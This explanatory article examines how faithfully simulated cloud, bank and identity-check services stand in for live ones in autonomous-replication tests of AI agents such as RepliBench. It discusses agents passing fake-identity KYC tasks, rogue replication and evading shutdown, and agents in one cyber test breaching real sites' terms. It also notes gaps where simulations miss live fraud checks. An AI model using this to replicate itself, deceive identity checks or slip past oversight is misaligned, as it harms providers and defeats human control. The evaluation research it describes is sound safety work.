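# How closely simulated cloud, bank and identity-check services match real ones in tests of AI agents

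## Simulated services in agent tests and what they replace

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using software tools. It runs commands, fills in web forms, reads the results and decides what to do next. Since 2023, several research groups have tested whether agents could support themselves without human help by getting money, renting computers with it and running copies of themselves on those computers. Researchers call this autonomous replication. An agent that tried this outside a test would have to deal with real businesses, mainly a cloud provider (a company that rents out computers over the internet) and a payment firm or bank, and might have to pass an identity check.

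Most tests of AI agents do not involve real cloud providers, banks or identity-check companies. They use simulated services instead, meaning any stand-ins for outside services. The live service is the real platform, with its real accounts, money and enforcement. A score in such a test depends on both the agent's skill and how closely the simulated service resembles the live one, and the score alone cannot show how much each contributed.

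One of the more detailed examples is *RepliBench*, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, announced on 22 April 2025. It is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing models. Its tasks include opening an account with a simulated cloud provider and getting past a simulated identity check.

### Why testers replace live services

Some earlier tests used live services, which took the testers a lot of work. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) at the non-profit ARC Evals, now called METR, tried four agents on twelve tasks. The agents browsed the open web, and two of the tasks came with a real account at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, which the testers had opened themselves. Agents at the time often failed to create accounts with web services, so for most tasks the group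 supplied the logins and tested what came afterwards. A human overseer followed each run, checked actions that would affect the outside world before they went ahead, and in rare cases blocked the action and made up its result. One task was to phish a student, who had agreed to take part. Any email the agent wrote went to the overseer, who simulated the student's side of the exchange.

Google DeepMind's tests of its Gemini models also used a real provider, Google Cloud, which has the same owner as Google DeepMind. According to *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), one task was to install a small open model on a Google Cloud server and use it to answer a simple question.

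The most obvious reason to stop testing agents on live services with a human overseer is the work and expense involved. Kinniment and colleagues made 48 runs. Ten attempts by seven models at each of 86 tasks, roughly the scale of RepliBench, would take 6,020. Few organisations could have someone oversee every run, and each attempt at a task that involves signing up would need a new email address, phone number and payment card. Providers also watch for people who open accounts in bulk, so they would probably treat a laboratory's thousandth sign-up differently from its first.

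Tests that use live services are hard to repeat because the services change. Kinniment and colleagues set their models to choose the most likely next word every time, so that an agent's behaviour would be easier to reproduce, but the web still changed. One of their tasks was to list the ten most-read BBC news articles of the day, and the correct answer changes daily. If testers run one model in March and another in September against a live sign-up page, they cannot be sure that both models faced the same page. A simulated service stays the same between tests, but interface drift can make it less accurate. Interface drift is the change in a live website or programming interface after someone has built a simulation of it.

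Law and contracts also push testers towards simulated services. Banks and some other firms must verify the identity of new clients through "know your customer" (KYC) checks. A tester who let an agent present an invented person to a real bank would risk committing fraud and would leave the bank with a false customer to deal with. Cloud providers and websites also bind their users to terms of service. In July 2026, when AISI gave agents open internet access for a cyber test, some of them acted against real people and organisations and, as AISI's *Incident Report* acknowledges, broke the terms of GitHub, a code-sharing site. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and tightened limits on internet access before resuming; its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes. Australian government guidance from November 2026, *Securing AI testing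 environments*, likewise tells organisations that test agents for cyber skills to contain them so that they do not reach outside systems by accident.

### What a customer meets at a live cloud provider

Opening a cloud account and renting a server is a good example because it needs most of the services that testers simulate. A person does it in a few minutes, and much of the process is hidden from them.

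The visible part of opening an AWS account is a series of forms. A new customer gives an email address, password and contact details, accepts the customer agreement, and adds a payment method and billing address. The customer then gives a phone number and enters a code that AWS sends to it. Some customers also have to solve a CAPTCHA, a small puzzle meant to tell people from programs. A guide by Proxima Research, an outside firm, describes another code sent by email. AWS says that activation typically takes minutes but can take up to 24 hours. It advises anyone still waiting to check for emails asking for more information, call their bank if necessary, and contact AWS support.

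Behind the forms, providers usually calculate a risk score, which estimates how likely a visitor, account or payment is to be fraudulent or automated. Customers do not see the score, and providers describe the process only in outline because fraudsters could use the details. Google Cloud tells people whose sign-up has failed that its verification systems analyse signals from their network and browser, and that it may turn down prepaid and virtual cards. Alibaba Cloud sells risk scoring as a service that examines each new registration on a client's website and returns a score while the applicant is still there, but this does not show how Alibaba screens its own customers.

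Most cloud customers never face an identity check from their provider. Whether they do depends on the country and on whether the account looks suspicious. Indian rules require AWS to collect and validate a customer's identity before granting access, according to AWS's *Manage accounts in India*. Google rarely asks for proof of identity, and only after suspicious activity in a billing account. According to Google Cloud's *Verify Your Payment Information*, it may then ask for a government photo ID together with the payment card or a bank statement, and may suspend the account if the owner does not send them in time.

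A customer with an open AWS account may still be unable to start a useful server, because quotas cap how much of a resource the account may hold. AWS measures its quotas for ordinary rentals in virtual processors. AWS's *Purchasing On-Demand Instances for Amazon EC2*, in the edition for its European cloud region, lists a default of five for standard servers. One of the mid-sized servers it uses as an example has eight, so a customer on the default quota could not start it. The default is zero for servers with graphics processors, the chips on which large AI models usually run. Customers can ask for higher quotas, and AWS also raises them automatically as an account builds up a record of use.

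The provider can also review an account at any time after the server is running, and can close it. Google's request for documents is part of such a review.

### Mocks, emulators and provider sandboxes

Testers have three kinds of simulated service to choose from, and they often mix them.

A mock is a simulated service that the testers write themselves, usually with fixed or simple responses. For the cloud account, it might be a web page with the same boxes as the AWS form. The program behind the page accepts any entry in the right format and displays a message that the account is open.

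An emulator is a program that reproduces a provider's interface so that software written for the provider also works with it. Programmers use emulators to test code without paying for servers. In the example, the agent sends the same command it would send to AWS to start a server, and the emulator replies in AWS's format. Emulators help less with the first half of the example than with the second, because a customer normally signs up on a website before sending any commands.

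A provider sandbox is a test environment that the provider itself runs, with no real money or customers. Payment firms commonly offer one to developers who are building a shop. It could stand in for the card payment: the agent types in a test card number, the payment firm's own software handles it, and no bank is involved. (The word "sandbox" has a second meaning in this field, a sealed computer environment that keeps an agent from reaching anything outside. AISI uses it that way. A provider sandbox is always the first thing.)

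Any of these can resemble the live service in one respect and differ in another, so two measures are useful. Interface fidelity means the simulation accepts the same requests as the live service and returns answers in the same form. Behavioural fidelity means it makes the same decisions, including refusals.

Suppose an agent has just opened an account and requests a server with a graphics processor. A good emulator returns a correctly formatted reply with a server identification number, so its interface fidelity is excellent. A live provider with a default quota of zero would refuse the same request. The emulator therefore has no behavioural fidelity on this point, and neither the agent nor the tester could tell this from the reply.

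The result is a false pass, in which the agent succeeds against the simulation but would fail against the live service. A false fail is the reverse. For example, an agent whose AWS account is stuck at the activation stage can write to AWS support. Mocks seldom include a support desk, so the agent could fail the test over a problem it might have resolved on the live service.

Testers can copy a form because they can see it. They cannot see the rules by which a provider decides whom to trust, so the decisions are the part most likely to go missing. For the cloud account, a typical simulation looks something like this:

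| Part of the live process | What the provider decides | What a simulation usually keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Email and phone confirmation | Whether the code is right and the address and number are acceptable | The codes, which arrive in an inbox or phone inside the test |
| Payment card | Whether to accept the card, and whether the bank will pay | The form, with a card that always works |
| Risk score | Whether the applicant may go on, and with how much scrutiny | Nothing |
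| Identity check | Whether the document is genuine and belongs to the applicant | Nothing, or a simple check in a separate task |
| Quota | How much the account may rent | Nothing, or a fixed number |
| Account review | Whether the account stays open | Nothing |

A tester could add any of the missing rows. A made-up risk score takes only a few lines of code, but it is hard to know what it should reject.

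### How RepliBench works

AISI began RepliBench with a diagram adapted from fault tree analysis, a safety engineering method that starts with an accident and works backwards through everything that would have to happen first. Here the accident is an AI system copying itself across the internet beyond human control. AISI broke this down into smaller and smaller parts until each was small enough to test.

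The top level has four domains. An agent would have to obtain its own model weights (the file of numbers that makes up a trained model) and replicate onto compute by setting itself up on new machines. It would also have to obtain resources, either money or computers, to run further copies, and persist on those machines while people try to take them back.

The four domains contain 20 families of tasks. The number of individual tasks is unclear because AISI's announcement gives 65 in its opening text and 86 in the diagram caption. The text gives the number of models as seven, but the results chart shows only the best five. The number of families is the same throughout, and AISI states its main results in terms of them.

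AISI ran every task in a sealed environment and, wherever it could, used simulated versions of outside services such as payment processors and cloud providers. The tasks range from creating a bitcoin wallet and making a payment with it to building a system that controls a whole network of machines. The two task families most relevant to the comparison with live services are both in the domain of obtaining resources.

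In the first, AWS Signup, the agent must register for an AWS account. The only checks in AISI's short description are simulated email and SMS confirmation (the top row of the table above).

In the second task, Pass KYC Check, the agent must pass an identity check for a person who does not exist by supplying a portrait and a matching identity document. AISI calls the system that runs the check "simple". It included the task because an agent that could do this would have a way to access ordinary banking.

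RepliBench tests these abilities one at a time, rather than having an agent open an account, pay for a server from it and then try to keep the server for a month. This makes the tasks cheaper to run and easier to score, and it lets AISI see which step stops an agent. But because each task starts afresh, an agent's earlier behaviour can't affect how a provider treats it later. At a real cloud company, an odd-looking registration can count against a customer who later asks for a larger quota.

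### The scores

AISI gives its main results as pass@10 scores. The agent makes ten attempts at a task, and one success among the ten is enough. This is a sensible measure for someone who wants to know whether a model can do a thing at all. It says much less about how reliably the model does it. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then

pass@10 = 1 − (1 − p)^10

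If one success in ten attempts is enough, an agent that fails fourteen times out of fifteen (p ≈ 0.067) scores about 50%. Since a family contains several tasks, an agent could also score 50% by solving half of them every time and never solving the rest. A live service might not allow ten attempts.

The best model in the April 2025 results scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and on 9 of the 20 in their hardest variants. AISI found models strongest where the interface was well defined. They navigated compute providers' websites, rented servers of a suitable size and handled cryptocurrency payments. They also had some success in persuading simulated people to give them money. They had trouble with the more realistic defences around model weights, and with setting up copies of themselves that would keep running. Some of the failures were not clear evidence of inability, because agents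 handed in incomplete work or stopped early despite instructions not to.

Every model failed the KYC task completely. AISI expected this to change, since better image generators had come out after it ran the test.

Models did best at obtaining compute, the part of the benchmark that relies most on simulation. In the real world, the obstacles to obtaining compute are largely other companies' decisions, and the test replaces those companies with simulated ones. Models did worst at replication and persistence, which mostly involve making software run on a network of machines. Testers can build such a network themselves, without imitating another company's fraud checks. The KYC task is an apparent exception, since it also belongs to the domain of obtaining resources. It is the task in which the simulated service is there to turn applicants away, and even a simple version stopped every model AISI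 tried.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, for which the government issued a *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) on 18 December 2025, gives newer figures for 11 of the 20 evaluations, drawn from all four domains. On this fixed set of tasks, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models exceeded 60% by summer 2025, a steep rise in a little over two years. The 60% figure is not comparable with the earlier "15 of 20", because it is a success rate over about half of the families, whereas the earlier figure counts families in which a model cleared a pass@10 threshold.

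The ranking of the domains had hardly changed by the third quarter of 2025, when the five top models still did best at obtaining compute and money and worst at replicating onto machines and holding on to them. AISI describes all of these tasks as simplified versions of the real actions, and its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that even a perfect score would not necessarily mean that a model could replicate itself.

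These are the latest public RepliBench scores, and as of early December 2026 they are more than a year old, so they almost certainly understate what current agents can do. AISI may well have run the tests on newer models, since it often tests models before release. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, found that several recent models could complete replication from start to finish in simplified tests aimed at cheap consumer devices, a route that doesn't require an agent to open a cloud account.

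## Three views of what a result against a simulated service shows

Researchers disagree about how much they learn when an agent opens an account with a simulated cloud provider, and they hold roughly three views. The overstatement view is that the pass makes the agent look more able than it is, because live platforms have obstacles that simulations leave out. The ruling-out view is that this hardly matters, because the test is meant to identify agents that cannot manage even an easy version of the task. The weak-barrier view is that live platforms would not hold an agent back for long anyway, because it could try again, use a less careful provider, get help from people or do without rented computers. The researchers do not use these names, and some hold more than one view.

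### The overstatement view

AISI wrote in its trends report that models were "currently unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions", even though the best had scored above 60% on its selection of RepliBench tasks. It explained that in the real world an agent would have to complete several actions in sequence, undetected. RepliBench tests those actions as separate tasks.

An agent can score highly on every task in a process and still have very little chance of completing the whole process. Suppose an agent succeeds at a task on one attempt in five. Its pass@10 score, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts, is about 89%. If it had to complete six such tasks in a row, with a single attempt at each, it would succeed about once in 16,000 tries (0.2^6 = 0.000064). These numbers are invented, and a real agent could often repeat a failed step.

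Staying undetected is a separate difficulty. An agent that makes a clumsy mistake on a live sign-up page might not learn that it mattered until the provider closes the account days later.

However, AISI's judgement also rested on failures inside the simulation. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, a news report on the findings, cites the models' weak results on replication and persistence. A model that cannot copy itself across a test network will fail in the real world whether or not a fraud team is watching, so AISI's sentence supports the overstatement view less than it first appears to. If models master these later tasks, the gap between simulation and reality will be the only remaining reason for AISI's judgement.

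METR makes a broader case, based on how agents perform in ordinary use. In its November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, METR considers the threat of "rogue replication", in which AI systems can get and keep the resources they need to operate independently of humans, and can avoid shutdown. METR described this threat in 2024 and treats it as one of two developments that could come before an AI takeover.

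METR assessed rogue replication indirectly, by giving the model software tasks and estimating its time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long a human expert needs) at which it succeeds half the time. It estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes. METR then extended the trend on deliberately aggressive assumptions and got a worst case of about 13 hours by April 2026. It thought that even agents with a 20-hour time horizon were very unlikely to be able to acquire and defend the resources they would need.

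METR's main reason was that agents do better on benchmarks than in messier settings. Agents that could solve hour-long programming problems also made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party. METR expected that avoiding fraud prevention teams and the police would require far more reliability than those tasks.

The forecast covered OpenAI's models for six months, ending in spring 2026. Its reasoning is still relevant, but it mixes two problems, untidy tasks and active opposition. The agent with the vending machine failed because the job was untidy, although nobody was trying to stop it, and better models may get better at such jobs. A fraud team is an opponent and can change its methods when agents improve. METR had evidence about untidy tasks, but its view of opposition was an expectation.

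### The ruling-out view

On the ruling-out view, an agent that fails with an easy imitation of a bank or cloud provider would also fail with the real one, so even a crude imitation can be useful.

This reasoning is used in safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. Engineers write them for nuclear plants, railways and aircraft. The simplest kind for AI is an inability argument, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes as the claim that a system is not capable enough to cause serious harm even if it tries. It does not depend on the model behaving well or on any safeguards around it.

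AISI built RepliBench partly to supply evidence for arguments of this kind. AISI says that, under its model of replication, "if models can't perform all these tasks, they likely can't autonomously replicate". On this reasoning, the simplicity of RepliBench's identity check makes the result stronger, because if every model failed even a simple check, they would presumably have failed a commercial one too.

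Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), from the Centre for the Governance of AI and AISI, worked through an inability argument for cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. Their method starts with a list of ways a model could help someone cause harm. Developers must test at least the easiest of these, because a model that cannot help with a basic attack is unlikely to help with a sophisticated one. For each, they choose proxy tasks, concrete exercises that stand in for the larger ability. They set a threshold, ideally by measuring how people of known skill perform on the same exercises, and then show that the model falls below it. The template covers only models that assist human attackers, and RepliBench extends the idea to models acting on their own, which the template leaves to later research.

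For simulated services, the argument needs two conditions.

**The simulation must be no harder than the live service.** A mock can be harder by accident, for example if it rejects an answer that a real form would accept or has no support desk. Attempts to add realism can also make it too hard. If a tester invents a fraud score and sets it too strictly, the simulation will look more realistic but turn away agents that a real provider would have accepted, which makes it worse evidence of inability.

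**The tasks must cover every route.** Failing a task shows that an agent cannot replicate only if every route to replication requires that task. AISI describes RepliBench's identity check as a barrier to traditional finance, but the models that failed it could handle cryptocurrency payments, which left them another source of money. Goemans and colleagues think completeness may be the hardest problem for safety cases in general, because developers can never be sure they have thought of every way to cause harm. For entirely new kinds of cyberattack, Goemans and colleagues rely on watching for them after release.

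Both conditions also assume that the agent was trying and that the testers gave it suitable tools. Goemans and colleagues treat this as a separate part of the argument, because a model that holds back or is badly set up can fail a task it could otherwise do.

Goemans and colleagues also write that proxy tasks should accurately reflect real-world conditions. A crude simulation can still be enough while every agent fails an easy test, because those failures support the argument that agents lack the ability. Once agents begin to pass, testers can't tell from a crude test whether the passes are meaningful. They then have to build a harder and more faithful test, or argue for safety on other grounds, such as the safeguards around the model. By summer 2025 the best models were passing most of the RepliBench tasks that AISI reported on, so the inability argument no longer held for most of those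 tasks.

### The weak-barrier view

People who hold the weak-barrier view doubt that a refusal from a live service proves much. Most of the works that support this view are about the dangers of replication rather than the design of tests, and readers have to put the case together from several of them.

One part of the case is that a test in which the agent works alone leaves out human help. Kinniment and colleagues did not require an agent to escape from its developer before counting it as capable of autonomous replication. They pointed out that the model's weights might already be available to it and that malicious people could train it further for the purpose. Someone willing to do that could presumably also lend it an account. AISI likewise concluded that the ability to replicate could soon emerge with improvement in the areas where models were weak "or with human assistance".

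*Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025) argues that cryptocurrency is so easy to exchange for goods and services that an agent able to acquire it can effectively acquire resources. If so, an agent that no bank would accept could still pay for things, though it would have to find a provider that takes cryptocurrency, and that provider might have its own checks.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, goes further and describes "Unstoppable Autonomous Agents" that nobody can shut down and that may have their own cryptocurrency wallets and social media accounts. It says the necessary abilities are already emerging. Its evidence includes the increasing length of tasks agents can complete and an experiment in which models made working copies of themselves on the machine they were already running on. The experiment is poor evidence about whether providers would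 refuse to serve such agents, because no provider had a chance to refuse.

An agent might also avoid cloud providers by spreading across cheap consumer devices, but Zhou and Freeman tested that route with some security steps removed, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026).

The most ambitious argument comes from *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review that draws on METR's 2024 work. It predicts that copies which are better at evading detection, making money or resisting interference would replace the others through selection. Fraud checks might stop nearly every copy, but the survivors would be the ones best suited to getting past them, and those would go on to multiply. The prediction has no experiment behind it and assumes that some copies survive long enough to multiply. Copies of one model also start out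 the same, so selection would have little effect until they begin to differ.

A sceptic can answer that refusals are useful even if they don't stop every agent. An agent that needs one server only has to find one careless provider, but a population of thousands needs many accounts, payments and processors, and is easier to notice the more of them it has. Live services might therefore keep an outbreak small even if they fail to prevent it. That would be valuable because Kinniment and colleagues were especially worried about large numbers of copies, which could turn even low-tech misuse into serious harm.

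Someone can take rogue replication seriously without holding the weak-barrier view. METR regards rogue replication as a possible step towards AI takeover, but in 2025 it still expected real-world obstacles to stop agents from achieving it in the following six months.

### False passes and false fails

The three views differ partly over which mistake is worse. A test against a simulated service can turn out in four ways:

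| | Agent would succeed in the world | Agent would fail in the world |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent passes the simulation** | Correct pass | False pass: the main worry on the overstatement view |
| **Agent fails the simulation** | False fail: the main worry on the ruling-out and weak-barrier views | Correct fail |

One can distrust a mock's passes and still rely on its failures, as an invented example shows. Suppose 10 of 100 agents could really rent a server from a live provider, and a lenient mock passes all 10 along with 45 of the other 90. Only 18% of the agents that pass (10 of 55) could rent a real server, so a pass is weak evidence. But none of the 45 that fail could, so a failure is conclusive.

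Now suppose the mock has a fault that makes two of the ten able agents fail. Of the 47 agents that fail, two (about 4%) could have rented the server. Those two matter more than the 45 false passes to someone arguing that a model is safe because it failed.

AISI can therefore hold both the overstatement view and the ruling-out view by relying on failures and being cautious about passes. The views support each other, because the harder a live service is than its simulation, the safer it is to conclude that an agent that failed the simulation would fail on the live service too. METR reasons similarly when it treats benchmark scores as a rough upper limit on what agents can do in the world.

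A false fail can also do more harm than a false pass. After a false pass, a developer may delay a model or pay for safeguards it does not yet need. After a false fail, it may release a model that can replicate, and AISI warns that the resulting harm could be especially difficult to reverse. It makes sense for a safety test to accept many false passes to avoid one false fail, at least until so many agents pass that the test no longer distinguishes between them.

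The weak-barrier view makes the table harder to apply because it changes what "in the world" means. Suppose an agent passes a mock of AWS, the real AWS refuses it, and a smaller provider accepts it three days later. The pass was false if the question was whether AWS would accept the agent at the first attempt, but correct if the question was whether the agent could get a server somewhere within a week. Similarly, if an agent fails a simulated identity check but obtains money by another route, the fail may be correct about the check but is false about whether the agent could get money. People who agree on the facts of a test can still disagree about its result unless they first say which provider they mean and how long the agent has.

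### Questions that divide the views

Much of the remaining disagreement is about facts:

- Do cloud emulators return the errors and enforce the rate limits that an agent would meet at a live provider?
- How much worse do agents do on live websites than on copies of them, and how quickly does interface drift make a copy unreliable?
- How often do fraud scoring and account review stop a customer who has filled in every form correctly?
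- Are commercial identity checks really stricter than the simple ones in tests, as the ruling-out view needs them to be?
- After a refusal, how much do agents gain from retries, other providers, human helpers or other hardware?
- Do agents behave differently when they notice a simulation, or when they mistake a live service for one?
- Has anyone compared a simulation with its live service closely enough to say how often the results would differ?

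## Error messages and rate limits in cloud emulators and live clouds

Cloud emulators often respond differently from the services they imitate, accepting some requests that the live service would refuse and refusing others that it would accept. Most of the evidence comes from software engineering, because programmers who test code on emulators need to know how much to trust them.

A program uses a cloud service by sending it requests over the web. Each type of request, such as "create a storage container", is a separate interface. The service replies with a three-digit status code, often with a short message. Codes beginning with 2 mean success, those beginning with 4 usually mean something was wrong with the request, and those beginning with 5 mean the service failed.

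### Sending the same request to both

Mazhar, Alam and colleagues made a detailed comparison in *Fidelity of Cloud Emulators*, presented at a software engineering conference in 2025. They studied two popular emulators, Azurite and LocalStack. Microsoft provides Azurite for its Azure cloud storage services, and an independent company makes LocalStack, which imitates AWS.

The group used differential testing, which gives two systems the same input and compares their behavior. A program generated sequences of requests, varying the values within the limits of the providers' published specifications. It sent each sequence to both the emulator and the live service, then compared the status codes, error messages and stored data. According to *Understanding and Improving the Fidelity of Local Developer Testing for Cloud-Based Software* (Mazhar, 2024), the thesis behind the paper, the program ran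 for more than ten hours on each emulator and stopped when it found nothing new. The group then traced every difference to its cause.

They found different behaviour in 94 of 255 interfaces:

| Live service | Emulator | Interfaces | Interfaces that behaved differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure Blob (file storage) | Azurite | 72 | 31 (43%) |
| Azure Table (simple database) | Azurite | 15 | 1 (7%) |
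| Azure Queue (message storage) | Azurite | 18 | 2 (11%) |
| AWS S3 (file storage) | LocalStack | 97 | 33 (34%) |
| AWS DynamoDB (database) | LocalStack | 53 | 27 (51%) |
| All five | | 255 | 94 (37%) |

The emulators' own developers had listed 37 of the 94 as fully supported, so their routine checks had missed the differences.

The 94 interfaces contained 98 separate discrepancies. In 35 of them, the emulator accepted a request that the live service refused, and in 45 it refused one that the live service accepted. In the other 18, both refused the request but returned different errors.

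Azure and its emulator Azurite respond differently when a client deletes a storage container and then creates one with the same name. Azure deletes the old container in the background, which takes longer when it holds more data. If the client tries to create the new container too soon, Azure returns an error saying that the old one is still being deleted and that the client should try later. Azurite deletes the container at once, so the second request always succeeds. An agent that hasn't learned to wait would therefore do well on Azurite but get stuck on Azure.

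Other differences are harder to notice because the replies match. When a client asks to restore a deleted container, Azure restores it with its contents, but Azurite creates an empty one and sends the same reply. Mazhar and colleagues found seven discrepancies like this, which can be detected only by checking the stored data.

About a third of the discrepancies come from gaps in the providers' specifications. Emulator developers generate much of their code from these files, which omit many rules that the providers explain only in prose. Permission checks are a common example. AWS and Azure refuse requests to change security settings from a client without authorisation, while the emulators often accept them. This accounts for 8% of the discrepancies, but it matters more for agent tests than that share suggests, because the agent may not encounter a refusal that the real cloud would give. Another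 46%, according to Mazhar and colleagues, are bugs and unfinished features in the implementations. The rest involve behaviour that the specifications do not cover, such as whether a deletion finishes before the reply arrives.

Two of the bugs were in Azure itself. In one, a client requests an excessively long lock on a file. Azurite correctly responds that the value is invalid, while Azure returns an internal error, which an exact emulator would have to reproduce.

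### What the differences do to test results

The group ran the existing tests of ten established open-source projects against both the emulators and the live services. Five of the projects had tests whose results differed between the two. Of these 100 tests, 96 passed on the emulator and failed on the live service, and four did the reverse.

Of the 100 tests, 79 belong to a single project, DurableTask. Even so, the 96 to 4 split is surprising, because the emulators wrongly refused requests more often than they wrongly accepted them. The most likely reason is that nine of the ten projects already used emulators for their automated tests. Developers notice and deal with tests that fail on the emulator, but they have no reason to look into tests that wrongly pass.

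The same thing probably happens when researchers build tasks for agents. They usually check that someone can complete a task before they give it to a model. This check reveals whether a simulated service makes the task impossible, but not whether it makes the task too easy.

Checking that a task can be completed in a simulation doesn't catch every false fail, because the simulation can make the task harder without making it impossible. If an agent requests too many messages at once from Azure's message queue service, the error message gives the permitted range, 1 to 32, and the agent can correct its request immediately. Azurite, which emulates the service, replies only "Bad Request", so the agent has to guess what went wrong. A tester who already knows the range would not notice this problem. It is a problem for the view that failure in a simulation rules out success on the live service,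 since that view requires the simulation to be no harder.

The 37% figure applies to storage and databases. The group did not test account registration or server rental, which an agent would need first, and did not test timeouts or performance. It used only the providers' Python libraries. A mock that a tester writes in an afternoon could be much less faithful than Azurite or LocalStack, which have had years of work, but it could also be more faithful on the few requests a particular task needs.

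### Emulators generated from documentation

Emulators also leave out many of the real services' interfaces. *A Case for Learned Cloud Emulators* (Bhatnagar, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) counted the interfaces in four AWS services and found that Moto, the software underneath LocalStack, could imitate 236 of 731, about 32%. It could imitate 177 of 571 for EC2, the service that rents out servers, and 5 of 45 for AWS's network firewall. A program using Moto could create a firewall but not delete it.

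A missing interface matters only if an agent needs it, and most tasks need few. In the study by Mazhar and colleagues, the projects' tests never used 62 of Azure's 105 storage interfaces. Agents are less predictable than fixed programs, however, so an agent that sets up a server in an unusual but valid way may need a feature the emulator lacks.

Tests of replication have a more basic problem, because such an emulator creates no machine when a program requests a server. It only records a name, a location and a state, so an agent has nowhere to install a copy of itself. Testers who want to see what an agent does after renting a server have to put a real computer behind the simulated one.

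Bhatnagar and colleagues propose having a language model build the emulator from the provider's documentation. This runs to more than 4,000 pages for EC2 alone. Their method has three steps:

1. A program sorts the documentation by resource, such as a server, a network or a public internet address.
2. A language model turns each resource into a state machine, a formal description of the conditions the resource can be in and the requests that move it from one to another. The description includes the rules for refusal. A public address might be idle or attached to a network card, for example, and the provider will not delete it while it is attached. Ordinary software then runs these descriptions as an emulator.
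3. The emulator and the live cloud receive the same test requests. Where the answers differ, the model looks for the cause and corrects the description.

The second step is meant to prevent a common error. For example, Moto lets a client delete a private network that still has an internet gateway attached, while AWS rejects the request because the gateway depends on the network. A set of linked state machines has an obvious place for a rule like this.

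The prototype covered all 45 firewall interfaces. The group compared the prototype's answers with AWS's on 12 short sequences of requests. The prototype matched AWS on all four sequences that set up resources, all four that changed existing ones, and three of the four that tested unusual cases. An emulator that the same language model wrote directly, without state machines, matched AWS on only three of the 12. The results are encouraging but come from a very small test, and the group calls them preliminary.

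Project Vera's *No More Manual Mocks* (2026), by the same researchers, suggests using such an emulator as a "Cloud Gym" where AI agents could practise. This would probably prepare them well for the technical side of running servers, but not for dealing with the provider's decisions about whom to trust, which the documentation mostly leaves out.

### Recorded answers and improvised ones

Another way to build a simulated service is to record the live one and replay its responses. This works well until a client does something not in the recording. *MIRAGE* (Zhang, 2026) compared recordings with a language model that predicts the service's reply to each request as it arrives.

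The comparison used 14 pairs of services in which one calls the other, taken from two well-known demonstration shops and a small system that Zhang wrote for the purpose. Zhang ran 110 scenarios, each a short series of requests, against the real service and each simulation, and scored the replies by two standards. The looser standard required the same status codes and fields. The stricter one also required that the values the calling program relies on be correct.

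| Simulation | Right form | Right form and values |
|---|---|---|
| Playing back the closest recorded answer | 11% | 0% |
| Rules extracted from recordings | 13% | 1% |
| Adapting real recorded replies to the new request | 37% | 7% |
| Language model without the service's source code | 33% | 18% |
| The same, with one example reply for each interface | 77% | 40% |
| Language model with the service's source code | 99% | 93% |

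One shop's payment service declines any charge above $100. The service declined a test charge of $100.01, but the recording approved it because the recording contained no declined payments. The model that had the source code could read the limit and apply it.

The scores for recordings look worse than they would in everyday use. Zhang chose scenarios that concentrate on errors and unusual cases, and for two of the three systems the recordings held only the request type and status code, not the content of the reply. But even with real replies to work with, the method in the third row got the values right in only 7% of cases.

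The 18% is the most relevant figure for tests of AI agents, because testers don't have the source code of AWS or a bank, and that model had to work without source code too. It did have the calling program's code and a summary of past traffic. It did perfectly on one shop's basket, whose behaviour is easy to infer from how other programs use it. It scored only 9% on a service that manages customer accounts, because the right answers depended on account data it could not see, and a bank's answers also depend heavily on such data.

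Two stronger models, Claude Opus and GPT-5.5, together solved only 11 of the 90 failed scenarios Zhang gave them. Providing a single example reply for each interface helped far more, as the table shows. Testers can get example replies by opening and using an ordinary account with a provider, so they can probably make a simulation whose replies have the right form. Getting the decisions right is harder, because testers can't tell from an approved $40 payment that the limit is $100.

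The services in this experiment were also small, with code short enough for a model to read in one go. A real payment firm has far more rules, some of which change from week to week.

### How a rate limit works

None of these three comparisons measured rate limits, the caps on how many requests a client may send in a given time. Zhang lists them among the scenarios' omissions. Live providers enforce rate limits, and the rules are unusually easy to copy because providers publish the numbers.

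AWS's *Request throttling for the Amazon EC2 API* describes how AWS limits requests with token buckets. Each account has a separate bucket for each type of request in each region. A request uses one token, and AWS adds tokens at a fixed rate until the bucket is full. If the bucket is empty, AWS refuses the request and returns an error code indicating that the client has exceeded its limit. For many requests that only look up information, the bucket holds 100 tokens and gains 20 a second.

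Suppose, as an invented example, that an agent runs a script that sends 50 of these requests a second. The bucket loses 50 tokens a second and gains 20, so

time until the bucket is empty = 100 ÷ (50 − 20) ≈ 3.3 seconds

After that, only the 20 new tokens a second are available for 50 requests, so

share of requests refused = (50 − 20) ÷ 50 = 60%

About 167 requests get through before the first refusal, so a test in which the agent makes 150 requests would give the same result with or without a rate limit.

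An agent that chooses its actions one at a time will rarely reach 50 requests a second, because the model needs a few seconds to produce each one. Scripts can reach it easily, and so can a large number of agents that share an account. The limits for starting servers are also much tighter. That bucket holds five tokens and gains two a second, so a script that sent ten requests a second would empty it in about 0.6 seconds and then have 80% of its requests refused. (AWS also limits the number of servers started, with a separate bucket of 1,000, but a new account would hit its quota long before that.)

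AWS advises clients that hit a rate limit to retry after a wait that grows with each refusal and varies randomly, up to a maximum number of attempts. Its software libraries retry automatically. For a client that follows this advice, a rate limit only causes a delay. Leaving rate limits out of a simulation should therefore produce false passes mainly for agents that respond badly to them, for instance by repeating a request as fast as they can or by concluding that the service is broken.

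### Sandboxes that are stricter than the live service

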